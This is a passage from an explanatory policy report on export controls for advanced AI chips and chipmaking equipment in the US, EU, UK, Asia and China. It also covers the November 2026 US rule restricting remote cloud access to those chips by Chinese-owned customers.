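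The government collects its 25% through a tariff. On 14 January 2026 the White House imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for chips that will be used in US data centres, research, start-ups and some other domestic settings. The licensing route covers only exports from the United States, and the testing has to take place there. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the country before it can go to China, and it becomes liable for the tariff on entry. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also concludes that the licensing policy and the tariff appear to be linked. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charges the tariff on import.

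### Smuggling and location checks

A licence system does little to stop people who export chips without applying. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. The case is strong evidence that organised smuggling happens, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many chips reach China in total.

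The best-known current inquiry, into the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, has produced much weaker public evidence. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 on suspicion that it was routing Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). As of 1 December 2026, neither department had announced charges, and much of the published account came from unnamed officials. Both departments have said they will pursue Megaspeed criminally if investigators establish violations, according to Open Magazine's *US Vows Legal Action Against Megaspeed in Chip Probe* (2026). CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reports that lawmakers and states have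 also questioned whether Nvidia skirted the export rules.

The case shows how much enforcement depends on cooperation between governments, whatever investigators find. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". If that is right, the two governments were not sharing what they knew, even though both had reasons to find out where the chips went.

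Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House the same month. The bill as introduced would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported, starting six months after it became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorised location. BIS didn't include location checks among the conditions in its January 2026 rule, which requires only a description of the buyer's physical security.

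One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster. A chip in Beijing could not appear to be in Kuala Lumpur unless someone had extracted its key.

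This would help most with chips that disappear from the data centre that bought them. It wouldn't reveal who is using a chip that stays in place, so it wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. It could also put off buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip it sold in China, and cited American calls for tracking features.

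### Whether to sell to China at all

Supporters of sales argue that a ban creates a protected market for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Nvidia has made this argument for years. If Chinese developers can buy American chips, they have less reason to rewrite their software for domestic ones, and Nvidia gets revenue to spend on designing its next generation of chips. BIS similarly says the January rule is necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Licensed sales also give US officials some information about buyers and remote users, which smuggling does not.

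Opponents reply that the chips would strengthen Chinese AI directly. BIS makes much of their case in the November rule, where it warns that advanced AI could help restricted countries develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Those dangers are the same whether a Chinese company rents the chips in Malaysia or owns them in Shanghai. The chips also stay in China if relations worsen or the policy changes, and their owners will be able to do more with them each year as algorithms improve.

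The disagreement depends heavily on how many comparable chips China can make. If Chinese factories can meet most of the demand, an H200 mainly replaces a Huawei chip, and refusing to sell it costs Nvidia revenue without holding China back much. If they can't, each H200 adds to Chinese developers' computing power, and those developers will probably still buy every domestic chip they can get. Sales would then narrow the American lead without weakening Huawei much, so the case against selling seems stronger to the extent that the aim is to preserve that lead.

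The January conditions address only part of this. The supply certifications and the 50% cap protect American buyers from shortages and keep sales to China below sales at home, but BIS set no fixed limit on the total computing power China can acquire. The 25% tariff doesn't reduce the security risk of a sale that goes ahead, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

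## Chip export rules in other countries

An exporter outside the United States may need permission from two governments for the same shipment. US re-export rules apply to nearly every advanced AI chip wherever it is, and the exporter's own government may also control its export. A dealer in Frankfurt who sells a used Nvidia server to a buyer in Hanoi has to check the American rules, the EU list and any extra German controls, and approval under one set doesn't replace approval under another.

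### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Many national export control lists draw on that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members decide by consensus and hold only one plenary meeting a year. Adding a new technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement has become a serious obstacle since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other members can't easily expel Russia, because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and Russia would have a vote on any attempt. Founding a new group would also be difficult, because many countries' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists, and CSIS reports that European governments worried about controls that explicitly targeted China.

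So members began to act separately. During 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia, the Netherlands, Japan, Norway and the United States all announced or updated controls, most of them covering some mix of quantum computers, advanced semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. The controls covered many of the same subjects, but each government chose its own wording and starting date. This caused a particular problem inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. A company could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that didn't, and export it from there.

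The EU responded by adding the new controls to its common list. In explaining the change, the European Commission (2025) blames Russia's behaviour for the difficulty of reaching agreement at Wassenaar and records that all member states had accepted further commitments by 23 May 2025. The Commission could then add items for all 27 countries at once.

### The US exception for equivalent controls

On 6 September 2024 BIS created a licence exception that lets American companies send an eligible technology to another country without applying for a licence if that country has equivalent controls on it. The exception covered 24 technologies, and eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) had already adopted or announced similar controls. BIS assesses each technology separately, so a country may qualify for quantum computers but not for a type of chipmaking equipment.

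This gives other governments a practical reason to copy the American list, which they can do without a vote at Wassenaar. But the exception doesn't cover advanced AI chips, which BIS licenses under the separate rules described earlier. Even if a country copied the American chip threshold exactly, its companies would still need US licences wherever BIS requires them. CSIS also warns that the United States, which still applies its own rules abroad for AI chips, may go back to doing so for other items if partners don't adopt equivalent controls.

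### Which AI chips the EU and UK lists cover

The EU's additions took effect in November 2025 as the "500-series". In a code such as 3A501, the 3 means electronics, the A means equipment or components, and a number in the 500s marks a control that did not come from a formal decision by one of the international regimes.

The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) covers AI chips. Entry 3A501.a.16 controls any integrated circuit with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. TPP is calculated the same way as in the American rules, including the exclusion of speed gained from sparsity. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, far above the threshold. A related entry, 4A507, covers computers and assemblies that contain such a chip, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

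The American threshold is 4,800, so some chips fall between the two. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992 TPP

The A100 is therefore an advanced AI chip under the US rules but not under 3A501.a.16. The EU entry also has no density test. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of about 6.7, which is enough for the strictest American category, but the EU entry doesn't cover it. (Older entries, such as 4A003 for powerful computers, may still cover a server built from these chips.)

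A technical note in the EU text wrongly gives 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second as an example of reaching the threshold of 6,000. That speed gives only 4,800 (300 × 16), and reaching 6,000 takes 375 trillion. Malaysia's rules correctly use the same example for a limit of 4,800, so the EU's drafters probably took it from a text with the lower limit and forgot to change it. An exporter of A100s who relied on the EU's example would think they needed a licence under this entry, although the formula puts the chips well below the threshold.

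Two neighbouring entries are easy to mistake for AI chip controls. Entry 3A502.i covers equipment containing programmable logic, meaning chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after buying them. It counts the inputs to the chip's small lookup tables, and has no test of AI performance. A board with two chips, each with 150,000 six-input tables, reaches the limit:

2 × 150,000 × 6 = 1,800,000

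Entry 3B501 covers machines for making chips, and applies to a factory's suppliers more than to anyone building a data centre.

The Commission has since updated the list again. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB, the new version took effect on 20 November 2026 and covers more integrated circuits under 3A501. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions include some advanced computing chips and assemblies. An exporter whose chip is below 6,000 therefore needs to check the 2026 text before concluding that the chip is free to ship.

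Listed goods need authorisation to leave the EU for any destination, though a standing authorisation covers most of them when they go to a few close partners such as Japan and the United States. The requirement doesn't depend on who owns the buyer. A French company needs permission to send H200s to Brazil whether the customer's parent company is Brazilian or Chinese, although the licensing authority may well treat the two applications differently.

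Some EU member states also have their own control lists. Finland's covers high-performance chips such as graphics processors, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026). EU law lets other member states require authorisation for items on Finland's list, so a German exporter could need a licence for a chip that is on Finland's list but not on Germany's.

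The United Kingdom targeted AI chips before the EU did. It introduced its own national controls on emerging technologies in 2024 and later began replacing them, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. One national entry, PL9013.a.4, was aimed at high-end chips "most suitable for AI training", according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025), which announced a change to the technical limits. The replacement list, broadly in line with the EU's, appeared in December 2025. Further amendments were due on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), which reproduces the government's notice. Because the controls have been revised repeatedly, a British exporter should check the current UK list for the performance limit rather than assume it is 6,000.

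### Chipmaking equipment

Chip controls do little against a country that can make its own chips, so the United States has also tried to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. It couldn't do this well alone, because the leading suppliers include Dutch and Japanese companies. In January 2023 the three governments reached an informal "mutual understanding" (Rogowsky, *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, 2026). They never published its terms. The Netherlands announced matching restrictions that March and expanded them in September 2024.

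The Dutch national list now covers equipment for lithography (printing circuit patterns with light), for depositing and etching layers, and for measuring the results. It generally applies to every destination outside the EU. Dutch officials didn't want the Netherlands to be the only EU country openly restricting sales to China, where ASML earned about 15% of its revenue. They pressed for EU-wide rules, which would make retaliation against the Netherlands alone less likely.

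The 500-series gave them some of this. It also shows how much a control can depend on a single constant. Both the older EU entry, which comes from Wassenaar, and the new one cover some lithography machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. They calculate the smallest feature as:

wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how widely the lens gathers light, and K reflects how hard the manufacturer pushes the optics. ASML's immersion machines, which shine light through a film of water, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. The older entry sets K at 0.35:

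193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

The new entry sets K at 0.25:

193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The same machine falls outside the old control but meets the resolution test in the new one. However, the new entry covers only machines that can also align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres. More advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, fall under the control without either calculation because their wavelength is so short.

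Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023, and in September 2024 extended its controls on semiconductors, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes. *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), from the trade ministry (METI), describes a two-part system. List controls apply to named goods, and catch-all controls apply to unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons. An April 2024 ministry report called for stronger catch-all controls, clearer warning signs for risky sales, and more cooperation with countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Singapore and Malaysia.

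### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea belongs to Wassenaar and requires permits for strategic goods under its Foreign Trade Act. It matters to AI mainly because two of its companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In December 2024 BIS extended US controls to this memory, including memory made in South Korea with American technology. A Korean manufacturer that wants to sell this memory to China therefore has to consider both US and Korean law.

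Taiwan is not a Wassenaar member, but it has adopted similar controls. It also keeps a list of restricted entities, to which it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in June 2025. Taiwanese companies need government approval to supply them with controlled goods. This listing matters more than a similar one elsewhere would, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan. But controls on named companies are easier to evade than controls on goods, because a restricted company can buy through an unlisted one.

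### Malaysia's directive

Malaysia copied the American technical definitions more closely than the EU did. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry, MITI, issued *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), which covers advanced AI chips exported from or shipped through the country. The main code, 3U090, corresponds to the American 3A090 and has the same TPP and density thresholds. A lower tier covers some weaker data-centre chips. Code 4U090, like the American 4A090, covers computers containing these chips, and codes ending in ".u" correspond to American codes ending in ".z". A Malaysian exporter can usually take the classification from the manufacturer's American paperwork.

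Malaysia's legal trigger is very different. The country had not put these chips on its list of strategic items, so the ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all power over unlisted goods. Under that section, an exporter must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity". A restricted activity is supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do, so the term does not cover training a chatbot, even by a Chinese company.

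The ministry has described the duty more broadly elsewhere. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement issued the same day, announced that *all* exports of such chips of US origin need a permit. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters to submit an assessment form for any chip that meets or might meet the specification. The form covers the end user, the intended use and the final destination. The ministry then decides whether the shipment needs a permit.

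The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners reads the notice requirement more narrowly. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), it says that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction doesn't have to give notice. The firm also points out that the directive applies to chips from any country, although the ministry's statement mentions only American ones. The narrower reading of the notice requirement seems legally right, since a press statement can't easily create a criminal offence that the Act doesn't contain. But the main burden of filing the form is a month's delay, so most exporters would be sensible to file it anyway.

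If the ministry does require a permit, under the directive the application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin. The guideline's checklist includes the US licence "if applicable". Malaysia is thus partly enforcing an American decision, because a company that needs a US licence and can't get one will struggle to complete its Malaysian application.

An individual who intentionally breaches the notice rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $5 million) for an intentional breach, and can be fined RM10 million even for an unintentional one. These penalties are serious for a small dealer, but the top corporate fine would be about 3% of the value of the chips in the $160 million Hao Global smuggling case.

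The guideline extends the duty to Malaysia's free trade zones and lists warning signs, such as shell companies, unclear onward destinations and far more chips than a data centre seems to need. The largest gap is that the directive covers only chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, so it doesn't apply when a company in China uses a server in Johor over the internet.

### Malaysia and Singapore respond to the November rule

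Malaysia was already considering how to close that gap when BIS announced its new five-country licence requirement in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. The ministry also began checking with customs whether companies had re-exported chips from Malaysia, and whether any re-exports were lawful.

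After the announcement, Johari told data centres to comply with the US rules. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), so it has a lot to lose if the chips stop arriving. Johari also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they treat services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official explanation. By 24 November, it was also preparing an advisory about companies on US blacklists, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on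 alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December, when he told parliament that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but not similar conditions on investors from China or anywhere else. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Anwar said the condition meant that chips American companies produce in Malaysia could go only to the United States. The November rule, however, mainly concerns advanced chips going into Malaysia, and it is less strict for American-owned customers than for others.

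Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in the trade negotiations, or simplifying the rule for a domestic audience. Either way, Malaysia can leave the American distinction out of its own law, but it can't exempt a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor from needing a US licence. Malaysia could still make the rule harder to enforce by declining to inspect sites or share customs records.

Singapore responded more cautiously. On 16 November a government spokesperson said that Singapore did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Singaporean officials were reviewing the rule with American officials and asking companies how it would affect them. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and Indonesia asked its industry for comments.

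Singapore has its own list of strategic goods, which largely follows Wassenaar's, but breaking US export law is not automatically a crime there. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they lied to suppliers about where servers that may have contained Nvidia chips would end up. That approach works where a buyer made false statements, but it would be harder to use against a company that told its supplier the truth or was never asked.

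### China's controls on sales and purchases

China has its own export control law and, like the United States, applies it abroad. In July 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to 14 EU organisations, including the arms maker Rheinmetall and the semiconductor laboratory III-V Lab, after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ban also stops people and organisations outside China from passing Chinese-origin dual-use goods to the 14. A trader in Singapore could therefore have to follow both American and Chinese rules, depending on the shipment.

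These controls give China bargaining power because chip and electronics makers depend on its minerals. According to Rogowsky, BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. An export rule that one government can drop in exchange for trade concessions is a poor basis for a common safety standard.

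China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips. In 2025 regulators summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, then in September the press reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The press later reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Officials can change such instructions without publishing a rule, so a seller with a valid US licence may learn only from the customer that the sale can't go ahead.

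### How far the lists match

The technical definitions are the most consistent part of the rules. The United States, the EU and Malaysia all measure TPP the same way and would identify an H200 as an advanced AI chip. The legal consequences vary much more. Suppose a company wants to send loose A100 chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Thailand for ordinary commercial use. US rules require a licence, with a presumption of denial, wherever the shipment starts, so they are the rules most likely to stop the sale. For a shipment from Malaysia, the exporter would probably also file the assessment form, though the Act may not require it. For a shipment from Germany, the chips would be below the EU's 2025 threshold, so the exporter would have to check the 2026 additions and any national control.

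| Jurisdiction | Item | Trigger | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips with a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with high density; also chipmaking tools | Performance, destination and the buyer's parent company | Varies by country; Chinese-owned buyers almost everywhere |
| European Union | AI chips with a TPP of 6,000 (2025 list, expanded in 2026); programmable logic; chipmaking tools | Item on the EU list, or on a national list that applies | All countries outside the EU |
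| United Kingdom | High-end AI chips; chipmaking tools | Item on the UK list | Generally all, with standing licences for some |
| Netherlands | Lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment, beyond the EU list | Item on the national list | Generally all countries outside the EU |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and other listed technology | Item on the list, or suspected weapons use | Generally all, with easier terms for some partners |
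| South Korea | Strategic goods | Item on the national list, or suspected weapons use | Generally all |
| Taiwan | Strategic high-tech goods | Item on the list, or a restricted recipient such as Huawei | Depends on the item and recipient |
| Malaysia | AI chips with the same main thresholds as the United States | Known or suspected link to weapons of mass destruction; the ministry asks for a form more widely | All, including goods in transit |
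| Singapore | Strategic goods, largely following Wassenaar | Item on the list, or suspected weapons use | Generally all |
| China | Dual-use goods, including some critical minerals | Item on the list, or a banned recipient | Depends on the item; bans on recipients also bind resellers abroad |

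## Renting out computing power to foreign customers

Export lists apply to chips that are shipped, but customers can also rent chips and use them remotely. A company in Hangzhou could rent a thousand Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, upload its data and training code, and download the finished model a few months later. Until November 2026, US export rules generally allowed this, even though its Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a US licence to buy the chips.

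BIS held in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The customer receives the results of a calculation, and the chips stay where they are. This position mattered much more once BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022.

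Chinese developers also had trouble buying chips legally. By the end of May 2026, the US government had licensed H200 sales to around ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips because Chinese regulators had not yet approved the purchases, according to investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026).

### What § 744.24 controls

The new rule, § 744.24 of the export regulations, took effect on 19 November 2026. It leaves most of the 2009 opinion in place, so renting out a chip is still not an export in itself. Instead, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a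 Country Group D:5 country such as China.

The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, although the summary introducing *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly places it in arms-embargoed nations. The rule's 90-day delay applies only to data centres that were already serving these customers. *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports the delay without this limit.

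In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to find out. If a server dealer sells 5,000 chips to a new Thai data centre whose only announced tenant is a Chinese AI company, the dealer can't avoid the rule by never asking who the tenant is.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000 across all the chips combined. Morrison Foerster explain that operators must also count the chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese customer 500 H200s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million.

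The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Unlinking the sites would make it much harder to train one large model across them, because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. It would have much less effect on running a finished model, since each site can run its own copies.

It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H200s, each is far below the limit, but together they are above it. A cautious operator would apply the limit to their combined computing power.

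The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose an operator buys chips for European customers and rents them to a Chinese developer two years later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a licence, even if that party had no part in the original export. A supplier also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts.

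"Commercial recommender systems" are exempt. These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next, and BIS says they don't pose the same security threat. But they can run on the same chips that train language models, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide licence applications case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to own chips outside China. For example, if a Singaporean operator wants to buy 2,000 H200s and rent them to a Beijing company's subsidiary, BIS will consider the application on its merits, but it would refuse by default if the subsidiary wanted to buy the chips itself. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super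 Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as further aligning the controls on remote access with those on physical shipment, although the two are still quite different.

### How much computing power the limit allows

An Nvidia H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A customer could rent 757 of them without exceeding it. A quota in the abandoned US AI Diffusion Rule supports the conversion. The rule would have allowed most countries 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each.

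To compare the limit with the training thresholds in the frontier AI laws, divide the TPP by the bit length to get the speed, then assume how much of that speed the developer achieves. With 8-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed:

12,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1,500,000 trillion operations per second, or 1.5 × 10^18

1.5 × 10^18 × 0.4 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^17) ≈ 16.7 million seconds, or about 190 days

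A customer at the limit could therefore reach the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk in just over six months. Reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws would take about 5.3 years.

These figures assume that every chip runs continuously, that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, and that the developer uses 8-bit numbers for the whole training run. Large training runs can do better or worse than 40%. With 16-bit numbers, at the same percentage of peak speed, the chips would do half as many operations per second, so the times would double to about 13 months and 10.6 years.

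So the chip limit and the EU's compute threshold can cover different customers. A customer could stay below the chip limit and still train a model that the EU regards as a systemic risk. Another could rent 5,000 chips for a week, far more than the limit allows, and use less than a quarter of the EU's compute threshold.

The limit is strict for training the largest models. The earlier 400-billion-parameter example needed about 25,000 H100s for 90 days, and 757 chips are about 3% of that number. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight can hold one of the largest open-weight models, which takes up about a terabyte, and a customer with 757 chips could run more than 90 copies at once. BIS says it wants to prevent restricted companies from both training and running advanced models, but the limit does much less to prevent them from running one.

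### Checking who the customer is

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. In practice, an operator has to do several things:

- identify the company signing the contract, and trace its ownership up to the ultimate parent;
- find out whether the customer will resell the computing power, since the rule covers indirect access;
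- add up the TPP that it provides to covered customers at all linked sites;
- get evidence of the intended use if it wants to rely on the recommender exemption;
- repeat the checks when a customer expands, changes owners or changes what it does with the chips.

A shell company can defeat the ownership check. A Chinese developer could have a friendly businessperson in Singapore set up a company, put local names on the share register and sign the contract. The paperwork would show a Singaporean customer with a Singaporean parent. The operator might notice that the company is three months old, has no staff and wants to rent 2,000 H200s, but a better-prepared company will have an office, a website and an explanation for why it needs the chips.

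Customers can also split a contract. If two companies each rent 400 H200s for the same Chinese developer, each company has about 6.3 million TPP, barely half the limit, but the developer has 12.7 million. An operator may spot this when the two companies share a data centre, but is unlikely to if they use different operators, because operators can't see each other's customer lists.

Resellers are probably the hardest problem. Operators often rent chips in bulk to smaller cloud companies, which rent them out by the hour. An operator may know the reseller well but nothing about its customers. It can write a ban on Chinese customers into the contract and ask for regular reports, but it then relies on a reseller that earns money from each additional customer.

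An operator can see some signs of a large training run without reading the customer's files. Such a run tends to keep hundreds of chips busy for weeks and sends huge amounts of data between them. These signs help the operator spot a customer that claims to render video but is training a language model. They don't show who is behind the work, and a user in Shanghai can easily make a connection look as if it comes from Kuala Lumpur.

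The January 2026 rule on sales to China depends even more on the operator, because a Chinese data centre has to keep out customers that the Chinese government may be happy for it to serve.

The US government has also considered checks on cloud companies in the United States. An earlier proposal would have required them and their foreign resellers to block or limit accounts used by foreign hackers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. (IaaS, or "infrastructure as a service", means renting out basic computing power.) The proposal also defined the large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

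The November rule still doesn't appear to cover these domestic providers. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, not when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, the bill would do little about providers that choose not to look for misuse, though it would protect those that want to report a suspicious customer.

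### Megaspeed

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company supplied by Nvidia. US investigators suspect it of routing Nvidia chips to China.

The resignation, the business relationship and the existence of a criminal investigation are reasonably well established. The rest is alleged, and no charges have been announced. A banner above The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* promoted another of its stories, which alleges that the ties between the two Huangs enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), refers to an "alleged espionage scandal".

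The legal position would depend heavily on where the chips went. Moving them from a data centre in Southeast Asia to China without a licence would have broken BIS rules in place since 2022. If Chinese customers only used them remotely, the 2009 opinion suggests that the rental itself was lawful at the time, though the operator might still have needed a licence to obtain the chips if its parent company was Chinese. Press accounts of "sales to China" can fail to distinguish between these cases.

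The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, although *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) is presented as covering the first policy response to the scandal. On the day Huang resigned, The Information reported that officials were already finalising a "long-awaited" rule, and the House of Representatives had voted on the same problem ten months earlier. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own.

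### Objections to the rule

The most serious objection so far concerns data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster say the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these earlier deployments. A data centre that was providing more than the limit before the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions".

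Operators can fairly complain that they built these businesses while BIS's published opinion was that cloud computing fell outside its rules. BIS can reply that since 2023 it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) describes that requirement as covering exports *to* such companies, while BIS's introduction to the November rule has it covering exports *for* them. If an operator bought chips specifically to fill a Chinese tenant's order, the second wording makes it easier to argue that the operator needed a licence all along.

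The operators seem to have the better case when they bought chips for general use and Chinese customers came later. Their case is weaker when a Chinese company effectively commissioned the whole data centre and the operator owned it only on paper.

Operators must obtain a licence by February, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, which leaves it four weeks to make any changes before the deadline. Morrison Foerster expect the TPP limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of comments.

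The penalty is strongest against operators that want to keep growing, because they have a lot to lose if future export restrictions cut them off from next year's Nvidia chips. A company that already has all the chips it needs, or can buy Huawei's, might decide to keep its Chinese customers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close the gap more directly by giving BIS clear authority over remote access as well as over the chips. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to do this. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

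It is less clear whether the Senate will pass the Remote Access Security Act. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that the Senate's annual defence bill contains several chip export measures, including Senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act and others from Senators McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts. In early December, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass them. The article doesn't mention the Remote Access Security Act by name, so the defence bill may not contain it.

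A statute would let BIS regulate rentals even when nobody exports or transfers a chip, including rentals of computing power in US data centres. It would also make the control harder for a later administration to drop, whereas BIS can withdraw § 744.24 by publishing another rule.

### Remote access rules outside the United States

The EU restricts remote access to computing power only for Russia. Since late 2025 its sanctions have banned European companies from providing high-performance computing services to the Russian government and Russian companies. The sanctions don't stop a French operator from renting AI chips to a company in Shanghai.

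Neither the EU's export list nor Malaysia's 2025 directive has an equivalent of the 12,000,000 TPP limit for foreign customers who use chips remotely. The data-centre law Malaysia is considering might add one. Other governments may still be able to intervene in particular cases, for example under rules against helping weapons programmes.

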